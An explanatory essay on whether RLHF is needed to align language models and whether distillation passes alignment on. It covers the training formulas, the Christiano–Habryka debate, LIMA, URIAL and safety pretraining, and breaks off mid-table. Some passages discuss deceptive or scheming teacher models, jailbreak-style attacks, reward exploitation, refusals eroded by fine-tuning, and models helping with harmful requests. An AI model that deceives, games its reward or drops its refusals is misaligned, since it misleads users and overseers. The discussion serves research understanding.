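# Is RLHF necessary to align language models, and can alignment be copied by training on an aligned model's outputs?

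## How a text predictor is turned into an assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for adjusting the behaviour of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People compare replies that the model has written, a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and further training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. Developers apply RLHF after a much longer phase in which the model learns only to continue text. The first widely used chat assistants were trained this way, so many people credit RLHF with turning a text predictor into a well-behaved assistant, and some believe that training a model to copy good answers could not do the same, however many it was given. Anyone who wants to build a model cheaply also has reason to ask whether it can learn good behaviour by training on the outputs of another model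 that already has it. The answers to both questions depend on how each stage of training changes the probabilities the model assigns to text.

### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce text, software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text $s$ of $k$ tokens is therefore a product, with one factor for each token given the tokens before it:

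$$p_\theta(s)=\prod_{t=1}^{k}p_\theta(s_t\mid s_{<t})$$

Pretraining, the first and longest phase, adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$, which are billions of numbers, to minimize the average of $-\log p_\theta(s)$ over a very large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the formula in this form. The logarithm penalizes confident errors heavily. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69; if it gives 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Pretraining typically uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 1*, part of a course on RLHF. This phase produces a base model.

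Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, point out that minimising this loss amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the training text and the model's output. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and is zero when they are equal. A perfect base model would therefore reproduce how often each piece of text follows another in its training data. The loss has no term for what a user wants. They call this gap "objective mismatch", because training rewards a good statistical copy of written language, while the user wants a task done.

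When asked for the capital of France, a base model may ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy instead of answering, because one quiz question in the training text usually precedes another (Verma, 2026, *What Broke & Why*). Teaching slides from Calvin University's *Training Pipeline* list other plausible continuations, including four multiple-choice options, the single word "Paris" and a full sentence with the answer. On a web forum, the next line might also be a remark about the person asking. All of these are good predictions because all of them occur in the training text. Which one the model produces depends on random sampling and on the kind of document the prompt resembles.

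When OpenAI asked its base model GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced four more requests of the same type, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution (*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, January 2022). Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios that the model was guessing the pattern the text would follow on a random webpage (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022). A base model may also answer correctly but continue past the point where a person would stop. In Lambert's example, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, is given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base, names Bush, adds the dates of his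 two terms and stops.

### Copying demonstrations

The simplest remedy is to show the model what an answer looks like. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect demonstrations, each a prompt $x$ with a good reply $y^\star$, and continue training on them with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,\,y^\star)}\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y^\star_t\mid x,\,y^\star_{<t})$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta$ denotes the same network as before, now seen as a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible reply to a prompt a probability. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) differs from pretraining mainly in its data and in which tokens count toward the loss. The model still predicts the next token, and the loss is still $-\log$ of the probability it gave to the right one, but only the tokens of the reply count. The prompt serves as context, so the model isn't trained to predict what users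 type. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a complete modern recipe from Amazon, in which 27.0 billion of the 44.5 billion tokens in the SFT data counted toward the loss after user messages, system messages and tool outputs were masked out.

The effect is quick. In one of Verma's runs, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 in 313 training steps. If that loss is the usual per-token average, the probability that the model typically gave to the demonstrated token rose from about 0.28 to about 0.74. Verma sums up the gain as "form", meaning that the model now answers a question in the expected layout and then stops.

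The formula also shows that SFT uses only one reply per prompt. Training raises the probability of that demonstrated reply, which lowers the combined probability of all the others, but the loss does not distinguish a reply that is nearly as good from one that is dangerous.

### Learning from comparisons

RLHF adds that statement. It usually starts with a model that has already been through SFT. The model first writes several replies to the same prompt, which differ because each is sampled randomly.

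People then say which reply they like better. In a typical record that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date. The human rater chose the second. Such records are called preference data. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3, it asked raters to rank between four and nine replies at once, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The judgements are noisy. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues report in the 2022 InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, that their trained raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

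The third step condenses these choices into a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. It is usually a language model whose output layer has given way to one that produces a score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

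Two replies with equal rewards split the votes evenly. A gap of 1 means that people prefer the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the odds of a game. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the reply that won and $y_l$ is the one that lost. A reward model that puts the winner 2 points ahead has a loss of 0.13 on that pair, and one that puts it 2 points behind has a loss of 2.13. Adding 100 to every score would not change the loss, because the formula uses only the gap, so a reward has meaning only relative to the rewards of other replies.

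The last step changes the language model itself. It writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores the reply, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The usual choice in early RLHF was proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which keeps each adjustment small. No human takes part in this loop; the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it carried no labels. The replies come from the model in its current state, for which the technical term is on-policy, so the model receives scores on its own attempts, mistakes included. The quantity that training tries to maximise is

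$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's replies. The second subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model from which training started, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, explain that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single reply and keeps replies close to the kind on which the reward model was trained. The reward model is only an estimate fitted to a limited set of comparisons, so a policy that moves too far from those replies will produce poor text that still scores well.

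### One prompt, three replies

For this objective the best possible policy has an exact formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper that builds a simpler training method on it, state it as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The new probability of each reply is its old probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$, a number common to all replies that makes the new probabilities add up to one.

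Suppose a prompt has three possible replies and $\beta=1$. Reply A is correct, B is confident but false, and C ignores the question, as a base model might.

| Reply | Old probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Old probability × exp(reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.2 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.75 |
| B, confident and false | 0.3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| C, ignores the question | 0.5 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

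The products add up to 1.96, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The correct reply goes from least to most likely. The false one still appears about one time in seven, because removing it would increase the penalty by more than it would increase the average reward. A policy that always gave A would earn the full reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the starting point would be 1.61, for a net value of 0.39. The mixture in the table earns an average reward of 1.41 at a divergence of 0.74, for a net value of 0.67, which is the highest any mixture can reach.

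At $\beta=0.5$, the probability of reply A reaches 0.97. At $\beta=4$, it reaches only 0.32, and C, the reply that ignores the question, is still the most likely of the three.

Two other properties of the formula limit what RLHF can do. First, the truth affects the result only through the rewards. If raters had believed the confident falsehood, so that B scored 2 and A scored 0, the same calculation would raise B from 0.3 to 0.85. Second, the formula multiplies old probabilities, so a reply that starts at zero stays there however high its reward. Even a reply that is merely very rare may never turn up in the samples, and then training can't reinforce it. Verma met this problem when training a model to use a search engine, with an automatic check in place of human judges. Before SFT, every attempt contained a malformed query and failed the check in the same way, so the rewards gave the model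 nothing to learn from. After SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed, and reinforcement learning could begin.

Real prompts have far more than three possible replies. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{450}$ sequences of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute $Z(x)$ by summing over them. PPO moves toward the optimum by sampling, and in practice it gets only part of the way.

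### From Atari games to the pipelines of 2026

The method was used to train agents in simulated robotics and Atari games before it was applied to language models. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily demonstrate it or write a formula for it. Raters compared video clips one to two seconds long, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Other researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, and in 2020 Stiennon and colleagues used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts, releasing a dataset of nearly 65,000 comparisons between summaries. InstructGPT extended it to a much wider range of tasks in January 2022. Its training sequence became standard, with SFT on about 13,000 prompts, then a reward model trained using about 33,000, then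 PPO. Raters preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of the far larger GPT-3, and OpenAI made it the default model for its paying developers. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year and, according to Lambert's RLHF Book, made the method widely known.

Since then, RLHF has gone from being all of post-training, the developers' term for everything after pretraining, to being one part of it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three sources of reward now in use. The first is human feedback. The second is a program that checks the result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. The third is a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that another language model applies to the reply. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes production systems in which developers keep updating preference data and reward models instead of running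 the stages once.

Turning a base model into an assistant can now take many stages. Chang and colleagues trained Rufus-Air in eight, starting from a public base model with 106 billion parameters. They began with SFT, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, on coding and on following instructions, then three stages of practice with tools, and finally RLHF. They put the rewards that are hardest to game first and the preference reward last, so that the model would have less time to learn to exploit it. The RLHF stage still raised scores on tasks where no program can check the answer. On Arena-Hard v2, which measures how often a model's replies win against a baseline, the score rose from 83.1 to 89.1 on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 on creative writing.

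For its *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) models, the Chinese developer DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model, which returns only a score. Instead, the language model itself judges replies against rubrics, and the company reports needing only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek trained specialist models through SFT and reinforcement learning, then distilled their abilities into a single model.

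Distillation means training one model, the student, using another, the teacher. In the everyday sense described in Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, the student goes through ordinary SFT on a stronger teacher's replies, with no reward model or human comparisons of its own.

Lambert writes that model-written replies have largely replaced human-written ones in SFT, while the leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human annotation. They assembled nine million SFT examples from 17 public datasets, several of which contain replies by DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 or OpenAI's GPT-OSS, all of which had already been through post-training. A 2026 pipeline can thus begin with distillation and end with RLHF, and one cannot tell from the finished model's good behaviour alone which of the two produced it.

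## What "necessary" and "aligned" mean in the claim

"RLHF is necessary" can mean at least four different things, and each needs different evidence. One is that every good assistant needs its own RLHF. Another is that preference training must have happened at some point, either in the assistant itself or in the models it learned from. If Rufus-Air's developers had stopped after SFT and the model had behaved well, the first claim would be false, but the second could still be true because the assistants whose replies it copied may have had preference training.

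| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | No well-behaved chat model can exist without RLHF in its own training | One well-behaved model trained without it |
| Ancestral | Some model in its ancestry must have had preference training | One well-behaved model that owes nothing, even indirectly, to a preference-trained one |
| Practical | RLHF is the cheapest or most flexible route | A method that gets equally good behaviour with less money and effort |
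| Single-ingredient | Only one part of RLHF is needed: the comparisons, the reinforcement or the human judges | Good behaviour from a method that lacks that part |

The strict version implies the ancestral one, but not the other way round. The ancestral version is much harder to test. Replies by ChatGPT and its successors have been spreading across the web since late 2022, so if a base model was pretrained on recent web pages, its training data probably includes many of them. A clean test would need pretraining text from before then, and demonstrations that people wrote without a chatbot's help.

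The practical version of the claim can stop being true as more assistants become available to copy. Before ChatGPT, developers had no strong public assistant to copy and had to pay people for demonstrations, comparisons or both. By 2026 they could train on the outputs of many assistants.

Existing methods use some ingredients of RLHF without the others. Direct preference optimization keeps the human comparisons but drops the reward model and the reinforcement loop, in which the model writes answers and receives scores. AI feedback keeps the comparisons and the reinforcement, but a language model does the judging. Training on mathematical answers checked by a program keeps only the reinforcement. Liu and colleagues treat both AI feedback and automatic checks as extensions of RLHF. Under that broad definition, nearly every modern assistant has had RLHF, and whether it is necessary becomes almost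 a matter of definition.

### Who holds which version

The wording closest to the strict version comes from Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, who wrote in April 2023 that "we must use RL training" (Goldberg, 2023). He was restating and extending an argument by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, whose talk "RL and Truthfulness" The Decoder also reported. Goldberg meant this only for questions the model has to answer from memory, where training it to copy answers it doesn't know can teach it to make things up. He thought supervised training was very effective for tasks based on a supplied text, such as summarising an article.

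Goldberg also used "RL" for any method with an external scoring function, "regardless of its mechanics". He expected a second language model to replace people by checking whether a reply means the same as a human-written answer. That method uses no human comparisons or reward model fitted to them, so it wouldn't count as RLHF in the sense used here. He defended the need for only one ingredient of RLHF, the scoring of the model's own attempts, and only for truthfulness.

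Goldberg also doubted that a model could inherit the benefit. Developers were then training public base models on GPT outputs, and he predicted that these models would learn to follow instructions but not to answer factual questions truthfully. If he was right, preference training in a model's ancestry is not enough to align it. The ancestral version of the claim makes such training only a requirement, so that version could be true even if every copy were poorly aligned.

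Developers and textbook authors mostly write in terms of the practical version. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second generation of open models, describes reinforcement learning as "highly effective, particularly given its cost and time effectiveness". Liu and colleagues list practical drawbacks of using SFT alone: good demonstrations are expensive, a fixed set of them becomes outdated when preferences change, and qualities such as politeness have no single correct reply to copy. The November 2026 edition of Lambert's *RLHF Book* calls RLHF "a crucial tool", which is much weaker than "necessary". In his first lecture, Lambert does call SFT "still needed as a foundation" for the best performance.

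### Christiano and Habryka on ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. Some people concerned about AI risk had accused researchers like him of hastening dangerous AI by making language models more useful. Christiano replied that RLHF did not yet matter much commercially, partly because "imitation learning works nearly as well".

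Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was baffled by this. He commented that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of extra investment.

Christiano answered by comparing two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which had supervised tuning, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. Head-to-head tests he had seen suggested "real but modest" differences. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to converse with ordinary users and made it easy to reach, and because the public hadn't noticed how far models had come since GPT-3. He thought the effect would have been "very similar" if OpenAI had used "supervised learning on good dialogs" instead of RLHF.

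Habryka disagreed, and called this the likely crux. He considered RLHF "substantially more flexible" in the behaviour it can train for. He argued that producing enough good dialogues would have been far more painful and would have given OpenAI less control over details, such as keeping the model away from controversial remarks. Christiano thought demonstrations gave finer control, but conceded that supervised fine-tuning is worse overall.

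So neither of them held the strict version. They were arguing about how much worse copying was, and whether a company would notice.

In February 2023, Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, provided a test of the claim. Sydney had become notorious for aggressive replies, and one outside guess was that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. Habryka called the result "economically unviable". This is weak evidence, since nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the model. Another commenter suspected poor training, because Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though neither of those models had been through RLHF. This commenter thought supervised training on highly rated data could do much better. However, ratings are a form of human judgement, so such a success would refute the strict version of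 the claim but leave open whether alignment requires human judgement.

Another guess in the same thread, described as "pretty uninformed", was that the two methods differ modestly in how well they produce good replies and more in how well they avoid bad ones. If so, Christiano and Habryka could both have been right, one about typical replies and the other about the worst ones.

### Four readings of "aligned"

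That guess separates two things people mean when they call a model aligned. One is ordinary conduct, meaning good replies to the prompts most users send, which tests such as Arena-Hard roughly measure. The other is robustness, meaning good replies under attack and in unfamiliar settings. A common measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, usually disguised, that a model complies with.

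Honesty is a separate matter because it depends on what the model has learned. In the PRISM example, one model named Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president. If its training text ended while Zuma was in office, the reply was out of date but honest. The same reply would not be honest from a model trained on text about Cyril Ramaphosa's election.

The most demanding definition of "aligned" requires stable values, so it depends on why the model gives good replies and whether that reason would last. A model might refuse to help with a crime because it gives weight to the victims, or because refusals scored well in training. Two models that refuse for these different reasons could write identical refusals but behave differently after more training, or when a bad action seemed likely to go unnoticed.

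Measurements also show that a model can do better than another on one of these properties and worse on a second, which a single alignment score would hide. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. The distilled models were more robust to one attack on private data, leaking in 49.7% of cases against 96.5% for the baseline. However, they produced stereotypes more often under benign prompts, 10.5% against 4.9%. They also declined only 8.15% of questions about events after their training data ended, where an honest model would usually have to admit ignorance.

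### A student that matches its teacher on a test

Suppose a teacher is aligned in all four senses, and a student gives the same replies as the teacher to 10,000 test prompts. The student's replies to any other prompt may differ from the teacher's. How much of the teacher's alignment can we attribute to the student?

For ordinary conduct, the strength of a match as evidence depends on where the test prompts came from. If the student trained on those prompts, it may have memorised the replies, and a lookup table would also pass. If the testers drew the prompts at random from real use and kept them out of training, the match is strong evidence. If a student departs from its teacher on a share $p$ of such prompts, the chance of seeing no departure in 10,000 draws is $(1-p)^{10000}$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.0003. A match on all 10,000 therefore makes it fairly certain that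 departures are rarer than about 3 in 10,000. On a service with a million prompts a day, that still allows up to about 300 departures daily, though many would presumably be harmless.

The same figure is weak evidence of robustness, because attackers don't draw prompts at random. They reword a request until something works, in effect searching for the rare prompts on which the student behaves differently from its teacher, including prompts no ordinary user would write. Adding attacks to the test set helps against those attacks and similar ones.

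A student model can match its teacher's answers on the test prompts and still be dishonest. Suppose the teacher truthfully answers "I don't know" to a question about a minor poet. The student started from a different base model that had the poet's biography in its training data, but it has learned to give the same answer, which is false when the student gives it. Goldberg warned of this case and of the reverse, in which a student is trained to state facts that only the teacher had learned.

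The test is even less able to detect stable values, and an experiment on a simpler property shows why. Bruce W. Lee's *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, an essay about a 2025 paper by Lee and colleagues on making models forget skills, describes the experiment. The researchers trained one small model with an unwanted skill, such as Korean or multiplication, and a second model, the oracle, that never saw the material for it. They then trained two students to reproduce the oracle's outputs. One student started from the model that had the skill, the other from random parameters. Both ended with a KL divergence from the oracle close to zero, so their behaviour was practically the same. But when the researchers trained each student on the unwanted material, the one that had started with the skill recovered it rapidly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the oracle,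 a difference that their outputs alone had not revealed.

The experiment was about skills, so extending it to values is a guess. Lee guesses optimistically that if a deceptive teacher shows only safe behaviour, a student with fresh parameters might learn what the teacher "is pretending to be, not what it actually is". But by the same reasoning, a student might learn a good teacher's outward behaviour without its values.

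Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrustworthy AI systems safely, considers several outcomes in *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*. The student might become something like a mixture of possible characters that all act alike on the training data but differ elsewhere. Or the teacher's replies might carry so much information about it that training rebuilds roughly the same internal structure, including its safety properties. The student could get a perfect score on the 10,000 prompts in either case.

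### The question on the forum

When Lee's team announced the 2025 paper on LessWrong, a reader asked whether distilling an aligned model gives an aligned model. If it does, the reader suggested, a laboratory could align a small model, distil it into a larger one, and then use reinforcement learning to make the larger model more capable. The laboratory would not have to build a capable unaligned model first and then "wrestle it into shape".

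One of the researchers replied that whether alignment would transfer depended on the kind of alignment. For behaviour, such as not saying bad things to users and resisting attempts to get round the model's rules, the team's results "weakly suggest" that alignment would transfer and might even become more robust. The researcher suggested that this could happen because a pretrained model may contain many characters, some of them misaligned, from which post-training selects one, and distillation might mainly pass on that one. The researcher was unsure that distillation would reliably transfer anything about a model's goals or whether it is scheming. The researcher also worried about the reader's last step, the later reinforcement learning, because misalignment could arise then whatever the student had inherited.

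"Weakly" was the right word because the team had tested whether students recover languages and arithmetic, not whether they refuse harmful requests. The reply also grouped ordinary conduct with resistance to attack, but the example of the imaginary student is a reason to treat them separately.

In June 2026 a reader of Redwood Research's blog asked nearly the same question in reverse, whether an aligned teacher could accidentally produce a misaligned student. The answer was that this seemed "pretty unlikely". Researchers still treat the transfer of values as an open question. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, plan for a misaligned teacher whose flaws may or may not reach the student, and *Imprinting* (2026) found that students trained on ordinary tasks can shift towards their teacher's attitude to harm. Even if the answer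 on Redwood's blog is correct, it doesn't settle the LessWrong reader's question, because a student can fail to pick up its teacher's good values without acquiring bad ones.

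## What pretraining supplies and what it leaves out

The case for RLHF assumes that a base model cannot be a well-behaved assistant. The usual argument is that the training text includes insults and frauds as well as patient explanations and honest reports. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) notes that patterns common in the training text become common in the output, while rare ones stay rare. Nothing in the loss rewards good conduct, so a base model should behave badly about as often as people do in similar text.

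Some evidence suggests that prediction reproduces people as they are. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models matched human behaviour more closely than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The gap widened from one generation of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, to the next.

But the reply also depends on the kind of document that the prompt resembles. If $c$ stands for that kind, one can write the probability of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ as an average over the possible kinds:

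$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,c)$$

Suppose a question about a wine stain, with no text before it, has a 30% chance of being the start of an advice page, where 90% of continuations are useful, and a 70% chance of being the start of a forum thread, where only 20% are. A model that predicts perfectly then gives a useful reply 41% of the time. If a few lines before the question raise the chance of an advice page to 95%, the figure rises to 86.5% without any change to the model. The argument from the training text therefore shows that good conduct isn't the default, but not how much further training, if any, is needed to make it the default.

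### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. Alignment then teaches it only "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If that is right, a small set of demonstrations should be enough to align a pretrained model.

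The researchers tested this by training LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, with SFT on 1,000 examples and no preference training. They took 600 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from creative writing on Reddit, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the answers for the other 200 themselves. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's reply or judged it equal in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003, the RLHF model that Christiano had cited in his exchange with Habryka. In a separate check of 50 LIMA replies, 88% met the requirements of the prompt.

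LIMA's comparison with text-davinci-003 does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two models have different base models. LIMA is stronger evidence against the claim that RLHF is needed somewhere in a model's ancestry. Its base model, LLaMA, came out in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT, so the pretraining text can't have contained many chatbot replies, and people wrote most of the demonstrations. Human preferences affected only the selection of examples. The team took the top-voted answers from Stack Exchange and chose the Reddit pieces from highly upvoted posts, but did not train a model to predict the votes.

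Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, left the model's parameters alone. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011 tokens in front of every question. These describe a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and then give three sample questions with answers. One sample asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and its answer comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests other steps. (Developers can also train a model to behave as if such a prompt were always there, which is called context distillation.)

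GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the replies to 1,000 prompts on a five-point scale. Llama 2 70B with the URIAL prompt averaged 4.74 across six qualities, compared with 4.67 for the version Meta trained with RLHF. With the weaker Llama 2 7B, the RLHF version scored higher, 4.47 to 4.33.

Lin and colleagues also counted how many tokens tuning changes. They had a tuned model write a reply, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the reply so far, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's token. With Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The remaining positions mostly held stylistic words such as "Thank", "Here" and "However". The two models mostly agreed on words that carried the facts, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dogs.

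### What a few tokens decide

The tokens that changed also included "sorry" and "cannot". These fill only one or two positions in a refusal, but they determine what follows. At every later position the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had begun, so its agreement there shows only that it can continue a refusal that has already started. A small number of changed tokens can therefore accompany a large change in behaviour.

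*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, tested the point on mathematics by comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. The two versions gave nearly identical next-token probabilities at more than 83% or more than 98% of positions, depending on the training method. When the researchers inserted a small share of the trained model's token choices into the base model's solutions, they gradually recovered the gain in accuracy. Inserting a similar share of the base model's choices into the trained model's solutions removed it. Yet the training had mostly moved probability among tokens that were already likely, as the hypothesis would predict.

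*The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the URIAL count on models trained for reasoning. After SFT, 78.9% of positions were unchanged and 5.5% had clearly shifted. Reinforcement learning changed fewer positions. The count has held up well, but its interpretation has changed because a small share of positions can account for most of the effect of training.

### Later tests of the hypothesis

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested the URIAL prompt on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* and found that it did less well. They used MT-Bench, which pairs each question with a follow-up and scores answers out of 10. With the prompt, the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let them use, scored 7.96 on first questions and 5.04 on follow-ups. The finished GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 8.96 and 9.03. Follow-up scores were low partly because URIAL's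 samples are all single exchanges. Using two-turn samples raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still a point below Meta's tuned version.

They also found that a base model can do fairly well with no examples in its prompt. Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first questions when the software always took the most probable token and penalised repetition, compared with 7.00 with the URIAL prompt. Its score depended heavily on these settings, whereas the tuned version did about equally well under all of them. This fits the argument from prediction. A base model's most probable reply may be good, but many worse replies share the remaining probability, and random sampling will sometimes draw them, though less often after tuning.

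Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague word "superficial" with a quantity. For a model with parameters $\theta$, they define the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$ as the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score when it can use the model:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

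The program can contain a prompt, training examples or parameter adjustments, all of which count toward its length. Under the hypothesis, many difficult tasks need only a short program when a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the published figures are the lengths of the shortest programs the team found.

A program of only 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the base model Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. None of the pretrained models had scored above 29.6% without help. Reaching a base model's best score took much longer programs, about 3 megabytes for Olmo 3 7B on a test of following instructions and 6.2 gigabytes for the smaller SmolLM3 on GSM8K. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about a kilobyte made little difference. The post-training data included training examples for both tests, which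 may partly explain why shorter programs were enough.

On this account the hypothesis is a matter of degree, because the first large gain over the base model is easy to get and the last few points can be hard. But the tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the result is not evidence about whether a model refuses harmful requests or tells the truth. The team wrote "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid implying otherwise.

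Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, did test those properties. They froze all of a Llama 2 base model except its output layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, and trained that layer to match the probabilities of Meta's chat version. Whatever the altered model gained, they counted as superficial. These are their results for Llama 2 13B:

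| Version | Harmful replies to harmful requests | Truthful and informative answers | School mathematics solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80% | 23% | 6.6% |
| With the URIAL prompt | 5% | 50% | 17.7% |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 82% | 51% | 11.4% |
| With a new output layer | 0% | 55% | 22.6% |
| Meta's chat version | 0% | 71% | 32.4% |

By this measure, refusal is entirely superficial, while truthfulness and mathematics are only partly so. In one problem about pastry prices, the model with the new output layer set out its working as the chat version did, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that changing only the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, so a poor result doesn't prove that a skill is deep.

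"Superficial" also doesn't mean that the base model would have refused unaided. The new output layer learned to refuse by copying a model that had been through RLHF. Training on good answers can teach a model to help everyone, including people who want help with a crime. LIMA's thousand examples, only 13 of which dealt with toxic or malicious requests, left the model slightly more likely to help with harmful requests than before. In earlier tests by Zhou and colleagues, LIMA responded safely to only 6 of 10 malicious prompts.

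### Putting good conduct into the pretraining text

If the problem comes from the training text, developers could change the text. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues pretrained small models on text labelled with preference scores. A model trained this way still learns to predict both good and bad text, because the loss favours neither, but it also learns which label goes with each, so a user can ask for the good kind. According to *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), this method produced less toxic text than fine-tuning did in models of around 100 million parameters.

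Maini and colleagues scored web text for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite harmful passages with an explanation of the risks. They turned the worst passages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, then turned those dialogues into articles on ethics. They also put a warning tag into harmful text, so that software could later steer the model away from continuations likely to produce the tag. Attacks succeeded 11% of the time against a 1.7-billion-parameter base model pretrained this way, compared with 44% for one pretrained normally.

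Ordinary safety fine-tuning then brought both models close to zero. The difference reappeared when the researchers trained them further on harmless mathematics problems, which is known to wear away refusals. They used this last stage to find out which changes to the text mattered:

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
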